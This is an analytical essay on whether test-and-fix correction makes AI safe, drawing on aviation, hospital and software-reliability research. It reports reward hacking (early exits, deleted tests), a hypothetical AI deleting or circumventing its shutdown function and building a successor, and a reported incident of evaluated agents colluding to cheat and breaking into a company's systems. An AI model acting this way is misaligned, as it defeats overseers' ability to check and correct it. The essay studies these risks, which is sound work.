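# Fixing failures and hiding symptoms: what engineering and medical history suggests about correcting AI

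## What it means to fix a failure

When a car's oil warning light comes on, the driver can turn it off by repairing the leak or by removing the bulb. If the driver removes the bulb, the engine keeps losing oil until it seizes, with no further warning. Engineers, doctors and AI developers all face versions of this choice, and often nobody can immediately tell whether they have fixed the failure or hidden the symptom.

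Mending the leak is an example of failure-driven correction, which means making a system safer by finding out why it failed and changing it so that the failure does not recur. Removing the bulb is symptom suppression, a change that makes the visible sign of a fault rarer while the fault remains. Symptom suppression does not require bad faith. A mechanic who disconnects the sensor because he mistakenly believes it is broken has still suppressed the symptom.

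The driver could also top up the oil and carry on. Quality managers call this "correction". *Cause Analysis and Corrective Action*, a guide from the American standards body ANSI, explains that the international standard ISO 9000 separates correction, which removes the fault someone has found, from "corrective action", which removes its cause. (Failure-driven correction is corrective action in this sense, despite its name.) Topping up is often the right first move because it keeps the engine running while somebody looks for the leak, but it becomes a problem when people stop there.

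Hospital staff mostly stop at the quick fix. Tucker and Edmondson's *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003) drew on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, according to Psych Safety's summary of the same title. In that time 194 things went wrong, mostly missing supplies, broken equipment or wrong information. The nurses were good at working around such problems but rarely looked into the causes. For example, they rarely asked why so many security tags were falling off infants, according to the Harvard Gazette (2002), where Tucker blamed the lack of any "organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures". In related research by Tucker's group, reviewed in ISMP's *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, about 7 per cent went beyond the quick fix by telling somebody about the problem, and in a single instance somebody changed the system. Nobody in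 these hospitals was hiding anything, but the patients got their towels and medicines, so the managers got no warning.

A root cause is the condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and others like it. NASA's rules for investigating mishaps (2017) have investigators work backwards along a chain of causes. Suppose a car's engine has seized. The proximate cause, the one that directly produced the damage, is lack of oil. The intermediate cause is a perished seal. The root cause might be a garage checklist that leaves out seals. NASA reserves "root cause" for organisational factors like the checklist, and tells investigators to keep going until they reach one or run out of data. Correcting the checklist protects every car the garage services, not just the one that gets a new seal. The same applies to software. Faith Chandler argued in NASA's *Using Root-Cause Analysis to Understand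 Failures* (2004) that analysts tend to trace a failure to the code that failed and fix only that, so the underlying conditions remain and can cause more failures in that system and related ones.

Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, rejects the concept. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, he calls it "fundamentally wrong" to name a root cause after an accident, because a catastrophe requires several small failures at once, each necessary but none sufficient. But if each was necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented that accident, so accidents have several root causes, which NASA's definition already allows. Cook's other point is harder to answer. The mix of hidden faults in a complex system keeps changing, so an exact repeat of the last accident was unlikely anyway. A remedy fitted to its final step therefore achieves little, and may add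 complexity that creates new ways to fail. The words "and others like it" belong in the definition because a repair that would have stopped only the last accident is worth very little.

If the light comes on in the driveway and the engine is unharmed, the driver has had a near miss, an event that could have ended in an accident but did not. OSHwiki, the reference site of the EU's workplace-safety agency, calls near misses a free lesson. The number an organisation records depends partly on its definition, so the count can jump without any change in the danger. Under NASA's older rules, an event was a "close call" if it could have caused a mishap but did less than $1,000 of damage and caused no injury beyond first aid. In a later edition, which a U.S. Air Force guide reproduces, the damage limit is $20,000 and staff are to judge an event's potential by a worst-case estimate.

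### Why the difference matters for AI

Many arguments about catastrophic risk from AI depend on whether people will notice visible misbehaviour and correct it in time, and whether the correction will remove the problem. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe four ways humanity might survive. In one, which they call oversight, extremely powerful systems exist and people reliably detect and disable those that have the goal of destroying humanity. In another, humanity bans the research, and the three philosophers suggest using AI accidents, when they happen, to win support for a ban. Visible failures matter in both stories, but only oversight requires people to deal successfully with each dangerous system.

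The fullest treatment of the question is the chapter on correction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). Carlsmith counts as correction any case in which people notice an AI system seeking power in unintended ways and stop it, even if they repair nothing. Carlsmith thinks such efforts may well be enough to avert catastrophe. Misbehaviour in early, weak systems would serve as "warning shots" that are informative and easy to contain.

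Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, is optimistic about warning shots. He argues that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably they will not "plough ahead" building systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith doubts this, partly because developers may know about a fault and release the system anyway, for profit or to keep up with a rival. Carlsmith also expects some solutions to be "band-aids" that correct a system's visible behaviour but leave its objectives unchanged. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it not to tell lies that would be detected, and may even show it which lies those are.

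Carlsmith also expects warning shots to become rarer as systems grow more capable, whether or not anyone has solved the problem, because a more capable system can better predict what people will catch. Carlsmith made this argument in 2022 and presented it as one about systems that did not yet exist. Garfinkel's argument is strongest on noticing failures. It is much less useful once visible failures start to decline, since they would decline whether the repairs were working or the systems had become better at avoiding detection.

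### How developers make and change a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by calculating with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Developers have the program predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) in enormous amounts of text. After every batch, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the words that actually came next more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it is not yet a good assistant. Developers then train it by example, using the same procedure to make good sample answers more likely. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes a variant in which the examples come in pairs, and training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Finally, developers train the model by reward. The model attempts a task,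 and a scoring program runs the attempt and gives it a number, as *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes. The procedure then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

Each of these small automatic changes is a training update, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The model contains no list of rules that a developer could open and edit. Developers can give a finished model written instructions or put filters around it, but they change the model itself by choosing the examples and rewards that determine the updates. After penalising an output, a developer knows that it has become rarer but, unlike a mechanic who has replaced a seal, needs other evidence to learn what changed inside.

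Training with rewards can also lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward by a route the designers did not intend. Training on examples of good answers mostly avoids this problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a small example. The task is to write a function that checks whether one list contains another, and the scoring program runs three tests on the function and marks it wrong if any of them raises an error. A function that checks nothing and instead quits the whole program with the code for success gets a perfect score, because the program ends before any test can fail. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) points out that training reinforces such a trick just as it would a real solution.

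If the developers notice and start to penalise any answer that quits early, early exits will become rare. But a chart of early exits can't distinguish a model that now writes working functions from one that has switched to another trick. *Coding or Cheating?* lists several known tricks, including deleting the tests and recognising the test inputs in order to return the expected answers.

### The evidence and its weak points

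Seven kinds of evidence can help us tell whether a repair has removed a fault or hidden it. The most general is theory. We can use a mathematical model of testing and fixing to prove what follows from its assumptions, but it is always uncertain whether a real system meets them.

Long-run statistics, such as airline accident rates, cover real systems over decades, but they have no control group. There is no comparable airline industry that had the same improvements in engines, radar and training but never investigated crashes. Studies of reporting are closer to the daily work of finding faults, though a rise in reports can mean more danger or more candour. Tucker and Edmondson avoided this ambiguity by sending observers, which limited them to a small sample. All but one of their hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing, so the average hospital may well do worse.

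Accident investigations give the most detail on how a repair missed its target, but they are a biased sample because people choose cases that ended in disaster. Cook notes that reviews after an accident nearly always find a history of earlier "proto-accidents", which makes the warnings look unmistakable. *Behind Human Error*, by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, stresses that hidden faults can also sit in a system without ever causing an accident. No board of inquiry examines those faults, so a reader who knows only the disasters cannot tell how often the same warnings led to nothing. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgements of what people at the time should have seen, which Cook considers the main obstacle to investigating accidents.

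In randomised drug trials, chance determines who gets the drug and who is in the control group. The trials can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that a treatment improved a measurement while harming patients. But they test drugs on people, so any lesson for machines is an analogy.

Experiments on AI models concern the right kind of system. Unlike accident investigators, the researchers often know for certain that the fault is there, because they put it there themselves, so they can check whether it survives the treatment. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies of biology. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, uses small datasets to induce clear, controlled faults instead of studying misbehaviour that arose by itself. But a planted fault may not behave like a natural one. Wang and colleagues took 80 models that other researchers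 had trained by example to follow a hidden rule about buying cars, and found that they were damaged in other respects, scoring about 86 per cent of the original model's score on a test of general conversation. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules by training on pairs of answers, much of the damage disappeared. One tool for reading a model's internal calculations then improved most at recovering the rule in the models whose general abilities had improved most. That study was about detecting faults, but if the method of planting a fault affects how easily researchers can find it, it could also affect how easily they can train it away.

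Sometimes an experiment's design settles part of the result in advance. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses six toy settings with a very small model. Each has a cheat that an automatic monitor can catch in some forms but not in others, and the researchers tuned the settings until penalties failed to suppress the form the monitor could not catch. This is a reasonable way to test a new remedy, but it does not show how often penalties fail elsewhere. *From Rebound to Remedy* describes a similar choice. Its experimenters let the model tamper with the program that scored it so that they could watch the cheating develop. They acknowledge that real coding systems do not usually allow this and that withholding the permission would be simpler than the remedy they study.

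AI companies' reports on their own failures describe faults that nobody introduced on purpose, in systems that the public uses. But the company decides which failures to investigate and how much to publish, and outsiders can rarely repeat the training to test the explanation.

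## The argument from aviation to AI, and the replies

People who expect ordinary repairs to make AI safe usually point to aircraft. Flying was once extremely dangerous and is now very safe, and much of the improvement came from engineers investigating crashes. *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, is the bluntest recent version of the argument. Decker expects that one repair at a time will bring about alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend.

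### The case for patching

Decker was arguing against AI 2040, a plan for developers to pause once AI is highly capable and use it to research alignment before continuing. He doubts there is anything deep for them to find. "There is no grand theory of why airplanes crash," he writes. When metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators order engine inspections, which prevent further crashes from the same cause. Engineers also work to prevent crashes before any happen, by testing in advance, building in redundancy and watching for worrying deviations.

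He also thinks it is pointless to start early, because "you can't align code that hasn't been written." He argues that nobody works on keeping flying saucers from crashing, and that if somebody invents one, engineers will test and patch it as they do aircraft. His example is the discussion of AI in the 2000s on LessWrong, an internet forum. He grants that its members identified the basic problem, an AI doing things people don't want, and some plausible reasons for it, but says they imagined a program written by a person and didn't anticipate systems that learn from data.

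This second claim is a weak objection to AI 2040 because, as a commenter under Decker's essay pointed out, the plan has researchers pause when they already have very capable systems, and study those. The claim is a stronger objection to anyone who wants a complete theory of safe AI before building any.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew the same comparison with jet engines. He said in Paris in 2023 that people worry because they cannot imagine how a technology that does not exist yet could be safe, as if someone had asked in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe (reported in Fortune, 2023). In an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he mocked the idea that developers would switch on a superintelligent machine and hope for the best. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, skipped the tests and put a thousand people on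 board, and that airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering". TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error.

LeCun's hopes rest on AI with hard-wired objectives that it cannot violate, which is a different design from the AI that companies now sell. According to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he agrees with many safety researchers that language models are uncontrollable, but he is not worried about them because he thinks they are too weak to be a threat. That became harder to believe in 2026, when a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

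He also told TIME that explaining how turbojets became safe would take some very complicated mechanical engineering and thermodynamics, which fits poorly with Decker's version. Engineers have plenty of theory about why an engine holds together, even if there may be no grand theory of crashes. Inspecting for metal fatigue works because engineers know roughly how cracks grow. AI developers have no comparably good theory of what happens inside a language model.

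OpenAI argues for learning from use and has made it company policy. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could practise only by treating weak systems with outsized caution, and OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2 for that reason. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe, an approach it calls "iterative deployment". The company is more careful than Decker, and warns against assuming "alignment by default" because lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones. It reaffirmed the policy in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), after limited internal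 use of a new model exposed failures that its tests had missed.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, criticised the 2025 post because he thought it tipped the company towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In aviation, by contrast, a manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers. People who cite aviation in favour of early release tend to leave out this requirement.

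In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely less on repairing the AI itself. They think safety comes mostly from organisations' habit of trying new tools on minor jobs first. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might steal them or ignore traffic laws, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that markets punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

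An AI might behave well on minor jobs and badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's insides, and better AI also makes deception easier to detect. They would still put the main defences outside the model, in cybersecurity and in the financial and legal controls on important decisions, so that even a faulty model could do only limited harm. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, denies that such controls are enough without alignment. It also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, by which they mean one whose true size may turn out to be zero.

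### The case that repair can hide the danger

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agrees that trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again works in most technical fields. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he concedes that if this works for AI too, humanity probably survives. He therefore wants researchers to concentrate on the ways it could fail, the simplest of which is that people stop seeing the problems.

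Suppose a software executive, alarmed by the error messages on the company dashboard, starts paying programmers for changes that reduce them. The programmers soon stop writing code that reports errors. The dashboard then shows fewer errors, but the software still fails and customers are no better off. Over time the product probably gets worse, because unreported faults pile up.

Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI, has the same effect. In RLHF, the reward comes from people who judge the model's outputs. This removes some faults, but people repeatedly overlook certain kinds of mistake. They rate an answer with such a mistake as highly as a correct one, so training doesn't remove the mistake and may well encourage it. This can happen without a clever model or any intent to deceive.

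Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because he knows of no other alignment method that makes problems less visible. His argument doesn't fully support that verdict. It gives a good reason to expect RLHF to suppress symptoms as well as fix real problems, but no way to tell how much of each it will do. If it fixes enough, RLHF could be worth using despite the problems it hides. The danger also depends on whether anyone looks for hidden problems. An executive who read the customers' complaints as well as the dashboard would soon discover the trick. An AI developer can do something similar with a held-out test, which is kept out of training so that a model cannot pass merely because it trained on it.

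Such checks help less when nobody knows what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no laboratory trial would have revealed the harm, which emerged only after decades of use on a huge scale. Wentworth also imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. It works exactly as advertised, and people could test it for years without thinking to ask whether the same design would make a bomb.

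According to an older argument, the fault will return in another form. Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, calls a problem patch-resistant if simple fixes tend to "regenerate" it somewhere else. In its main example, designers give an AI a shutdown function. The AI, which can rewrite its own code, deletes the function because it will achieve more of its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running. The designers add a penalty for deleting the function, so the AI writes another that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise that too, and it builds a second AI to carry on its work while it is off. Each time the designers rule out the AI's best option, the next best is usually very similar.

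Patches may also fail because what people want is too complicated for a simple rule to capture. An AI with the goal of producing smiles might propose pinning people's lips into position. If its designers changed the goal to the brain states behind real smiles, it might propose heroin, and if they then excluded drugs, a genetic modification with the same effect.

Decker could fairly object that these thought experiments don't describe language models, which have no written-out goal that designers can amend clause by clause. But something similar can happen in training, when developers penalise a model for one coding trick and it switches to another.

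Arbital also gives a real example from the history of AI, which counts against Decker's remark about grand theories. Programmers once tried to capture everyday reasoning in formal logic. A ringing burglar alarm, for example, suggests a burglar, unless an earthquake has just set it off. The programmers kept adding rules for such exceptions and kept finding more. Later researchers developed models of cause and effect that covered all such cases compactly. Patching had failed here because the programmers lacked the right theory.

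According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, these best-known pessimists about AI think humanity could solve alignment with enough attempts, much as the pioneers of flight jumped off hilltops, and sometimes died, until they had a plane they could control. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, in six months. But a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from its first serious failure.

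They don't expect practice on weaker systems to solve this. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares argued that an AI that mostly does what its developers want while it is weak may still depart from their wishes in small ways, and that these differences can become very large once it is more capable.

The book's full conclusion depends on strong premises. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists them, including that a superintelligence would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that an AI takeover is plausible, but that the case for a probability above 98 per cent fails. The objection to the aviation analogy requires only a much lower probability, though, because aircraft designers never had to allow for even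 a small chance that the first bad crash would kill everyone.

### "Would this work on you?"

Scott Alexander answered Decker in 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and demons enslave him. The demons are huge and strong but very slow. A minute's work for him takes them hours, so they have him research their spells and summarise their emails. They beat him when he makes a mistake and beat him harder when he tries to escape, and after a while he stops doing either. Then he learns that they plan to clone him a million times and give the clones super-strength.

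Decker asks the demons whether they are worried about a revolt. One says that beatings have cured every problem so far and will cure new ones too. Another doesn't believe in armchair theorising and says that demons can only learn to control slaves stronger than themselves by working with them. Finally, Decker asks an old scholar whether he and the clones might obey only as long as the demons can punish them. The scholar clubs him for thinking that way and concludes that there is now no problem.

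Alexander uses the story to argue that any plan to control AI should be tested by asking "would this work on you?" Someone whose plan fails the test needs to explain why AI is different. Decker might say that an AI has no wish to be free, and that its errors are unrelated slips, like a missing comma in a demon's email. Alexander responds with an incident from July 2026 that has no equivalent in wind-tunnel tests of aircraft. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating worked together to cheat on the evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

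Decker might also say that training differs from a beating because the demons can only hurt him, whereas a training update changes the AI itself, so perhaps it removes the wish along with the act. Alexander replies that nobody knows whether it does. A child punished for stealing cookies may learn that stealing is wrong, or may just learn to steal when nobody is looking. He thinks current training favours the second lesson, because it rewards models for success even on tasks that can't be done honestly, and penalises them when somebody catches them cheating.

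In a footnote he concedes that two things make the Hugging Face incident slightly weaker evidence. A small but growing body of research suggests that when a model learns to misbehave in training on automatically scored tasks, the misbehaviour does not immediately spread to other settings. AI companies also seem committed to removing the kind of impossible task that led to the incident. He worries more that training as a whole pushes models towards unintended goals, even when developers run it competently.

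If cheating learned on coding tasks stays in coding tasks, it is a local fault, and patching works well on local faults. But good behaviour learned in one setting may not spread either, in which case developers would have to correct behaviour in each setting separately.

Alexander's question helps catch plans that sound reassuring only because nobody has imagined being subjected to them. But a plan that would fail on a human might still work on an AI. Alexander places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and humans, and admits that nobody knows where. He also points out that some people stay honest even when it is to their disadvantage, so deeper lessons can be learned, though he thinks current training does not try to teach them.

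### Where the arguments part

The aviation argument works if AI resembles aviation in the respects that let repairs add up there. Put as premises, it needs six conditions to hold:

1. People see the failures and report them.
2. The failures are survivable.
3. Somebody acts on them.
4. The repair removes the cause.
5. The fault does not adapt to the repair.
6. The system and its use stay similar enough for past repairs to count.

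Wentworth doubts that people will keep seeing the failures, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone will survive them. Carlsmith questions whether anyone will act on them, since companies may release faulty systems to keep up with rivals. Arbital and Alexander describe faults that persist after repairs or reappear in forms the repairs don't cover.

Decker's flying saucers bear on the last condition. He accepts, in effect, that repairs to an old machine won't protect a new one, and expects the old methods to produce new repairs. But those methods can be applied only after new failures occur. The faster AI changes, the more his argument depends on each round of failures being survivable.

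One disagreement is over whether AI errors are unrelated accidents or products of a goal. An AI pursuing a goal might look for a way round an inspection, which a crack in an engine cannot do. Aviation has faced opponents who did this. Before 2001, airline procedures assumed that hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, and the hijackers of 11 September exploited that assumption. Airlines have since reinforced their cockpit doors, but nobody regards hijacking as solved in the way that an inspection rule can solve metal fatigue. Even if AI systems have no goals, that answers only the arguments from Arbital and Alexander. Wentworth's argument still holds, because careless scoring is enough to favour hidden faults.

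The disagreement about survival is partly about testing. LeCun expects developers to find serious faults while the stakes are low, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that what matters most about a very powerful AI is what it does when it could take over, and that nobody can test this safely. Copying increases the danger, because a crash destroys one aircraft, but a company may run the same model, with the same fault, in millions of places at once. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a similar case, in which a misbehaving agent controls almost every consumer device, and conclude that society should prevent such concentration.

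Another question is whether penalising a behaviour removes its cause. Decker asks what is so different between training an AI to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill all the humans. One difference is that developers can run the code thousands of times a day, see whether it works, and correct the model whenever it doesn't. They cannot test the other instruction that way. They have to train on milder cases and hope that the lesson carries over, so they need to know what the model learned as well as how it behaved.

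These disputes leave room for the view that the outcome depends on how people organise correction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves supply some of the evidence for it. After a transport accident, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to a faulty product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, it is extremely hard to tell which harms the product caused, researchers still disagree, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Transport did not start out with its present standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not regard safety as the manufacturer's responsibility.

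Several of the six conditions are therefore partly a matter of choice. Governments can require companies to report failures and can protect whistleblowers. A company can release a new model to a few users under close watch, as OpenAI did in 2026, so that its first failures are small. It can also decide to act on what it finds. But whether a penalty removes the cause of a fault, and whether the fault adapts, depend on how training works. Management can help there only by funding the research and acting on the results.

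Aviation became very safe before anyone had worked out everything that could go wrong with it, so making a dangerous technology safe doesn't always require a complete theory in advance. But people cite aviation because it succeeded, just as Wentworth cites leaded petrol because it failed, so the example doesn't show how often things turn out so well. AI developers also test and patch, but that alone doesn't justify the comparison. If inspections prevent crashes because engineers understand how cracks grow, the comparison supports patching AI only where developers understand its faults about as well.

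## What test-and-fix can achieve in theory

Decker sees no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, but there is a small theory of patching, and it partly supports him. In 1996 Bishop and Bloomfield, two software-safety researchers in London, asked how unreliable a program can still be after people have used it for a long time and repaired every fault that appeared. They proved in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* that even the worst case keeps improving. Calculating it requires only the number of faults the program started with and the time it has been running.

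### A limit on the failures still to come

In this theory, a fault is a mistake in the program, and a failure is an occasion when that mistake makes the program go wrong. Suppose that a fault causes failures at an average rate of r per hour, and that programmers remove it after the first failure. The chance that it causes no failure in one hour is about 1 − r. The chance that it causes none in T hours is therefore about (1 − r)^T, which is very nearly e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718.

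A fault that causes failures at rate r has a probability e^(−rT) of still being present after T hours, so its expected contribution to the failure rate at that point is r·e^(−rT). This contribution is close to zero for faults that cause frequent failures, because programmers have almost certainly removed them, and for faults that hardly ever cause a failure.

A fault's contribution, r·e^(−rT), is largest when its derivative with respect to r, (1 − rT)·e^(−rT), is zero, which happens at r = 1/T. The worst fault is therefore one that would cause a failure about once in the time the program has already run. It contributes 1/(eT), so N faults together contribute at most N/(eT).

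For example, a program that started with 100 faults and has run for a million hours should now fail at most 100/(2.718 × 1,000,000) times an hour, or about 3.7 times in 100,000 hours. The table shows how much a single fault contributes at three rates.

| The fault causes a failure about once in | Chance that it is still there after a million hours | Expected failures from it in the next 100 million hours, without further repairs |
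|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 1 |

The bound is an average, so an individual program can do worse. It is usually too pessimistic, because a program reaches it only if all its faults have the same rate, 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the true figure is about four times better than the bound.

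Bishop and Bloomfield also compared the bound with records of real software. One type of telephone switch sometimes ran more than ten times longer between failures than the bound's minimum. Results from an older set of industrial data varied widely and were sometimes worse than the bound, perhaps because people kept changing how they used or tested the software. These were fairly easy tests of the theory, because Bishop and Bloomfield set N at about one and a half times the number of faults already found. Anyone using the bound on a new program has to guess N beforehand.

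### What has to be true for the bound to hold

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that people detect every failure and immediately correct the fault behind it. They also assume that removing one fault doesn't change the failure rates of the others, and that people keep using the program in the same way, so each fault's rate stays constant. These assumptions include five of the six conditions that the argument from aviation needs. They assume the remaining condition, that failures are survivable, without stating it.

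To correct a fault, somebody has to see the failure, act on it and remove the cause. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if poor diagnosis means a fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). The arithmetic is the same if people overlook failures, or notice them and do nothing. If only one failure in ten leads to a real repair, the 3.7 failures per 100,000 hours in the example become 37. The bound still falls as T grows, but it takes ten times as long to reach a given level.

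A fault whose symptoms are suppressed still contributes its full rate r for as long as anyone uses the program, and running the program longer does not reduce that rate. But the failure log looks better, like the dashboard in Wentworth's example. The log has become what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

Repairs can also add faults. In one experiment that Bishop and Bloomfield analysed, a correction introduced a fault that caused a failure far sooner than expected from the bound. They argue that this matters little in the long run, because the same bound applies to the new fault, counted from the day of the faulty repair. Their argument is good for occasional bad repairs but weaker for frequent ones. Programmers who start with 100 faults will have to remove 125 if every ten repairs introduce two new faults on average, and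 will never finish if every repair introduces one.

E. N. Adams's 1984 study of IBM software failures suggests that some large systems get close to that point. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that most collections of bug reports don't include how much people used the software, but IBM had those figures because it charged customers by machine use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults in Adams's data caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. It also cites Adams as evidence that after a long history of fixes, the next one is as likely to make a system less reliable as more reliable.

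Programmers find the frequent faults first, so later repairs help less and less, while the risk that a repair breaks something does not necessarily shrink. Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a few frequent faults early. He thought that once software has been in use for a long time, the typical customer is better off fixing faults that have caused trouble than installing every available fix as a precaution.

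The theory also assumes that faults don't adapt. A programming mistake behaves the same whether or not people are looking for it, so if it has caused no failures in a million hours, it is probably rare. This inference fails when someone is trying to cause failures, because a hacker who discovers one of Adams's 5,000-year faults can trigger it as often as they like. It would also fail if something in the system had learned when people were watching and kept the fault from showing at those times. A long period without failures would then be no evidence that the fault was rare.

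A change of use can undo years of repair even without an opponent. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the example of a tiny program with three equally long blocks of code. The first block always runs, followed by one of the other two. During testing, the program takes the left branch 99 times in 100. Customers then use both branches equally, so the right branch, which holds about a third of the faults, runs 50 times as often as it did in the tests. The reliability bound becomes 17 times worse. If the testers had divided their time equally between the branches, the change would have made no difference, but Bishop thinks real programs are usually too complex to test this evenly.

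Finally, the system and its owners must survive the failures. Programmers learn about each fault from a failure, so the proof requires many failures. In the worst case, where all 100 faults have the rate 1/T, about 63 have caused a failure by time T. If each failure had a 1 per cent chance of ending the enterprise, the chance of surviving all 63 would be about 53 per cent.

### Reaching extreme reliability, and knowing it

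US aviation rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flying hours. This limit is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. But bringing the bound for 100 faults down to that level would require running the program for 37 billion hours, which would take 10,000 copies running day and night about 420 years.

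Even if the program is already that reliable, testing may take too long to prove it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would take over a million years to see the first failure when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

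Engineers had hoped to save time by plotting how reliability improved with each repair and extending the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. The fitted curve implied that they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

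Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by calculating how much confidence a failure-free test justifies. If an observer knows only that a program has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of another billion requires a billion hours already observed. Likewise, if an AI system gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure, and the testers know nothing else about it, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 10,000.

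An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can become more confident, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual reasons and found them weak. For example, if a method of writing software has met its target in all ten projects so far, they put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11 in 12. A single failure can badly damage such confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that under some cautious starting beliefs, no amount of perfect running after one failure can restore it, because the assessor can no longer suppose that the software might be free of faults.

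Extreme reliability may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the US, which contained complex software and reportedly met a target of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they argue that nobody can know beforehand that a new system will do so well. Strigini (2025) was still asking, in the talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, what regulators should do about expensive analyses that predict accidents will be very improbable and are so often wrong.

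Engineers can instead design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be as reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers may never assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate equipment has to provide the rest of the protection.

### Why the missile builders stopped waiting for accidents

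After the Second World War, the US Air Force improved its aircraft by a method engineers called "fly-fix-fly". Investigators worked out why an aircraft had crashed, engineers changed the design or the procedures, and the lessons eventually went into standards. Fly-fix-fly is a clear example of failure-driven correction. It stopped accidents from recurring, but between 1952 and 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people died, according to a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

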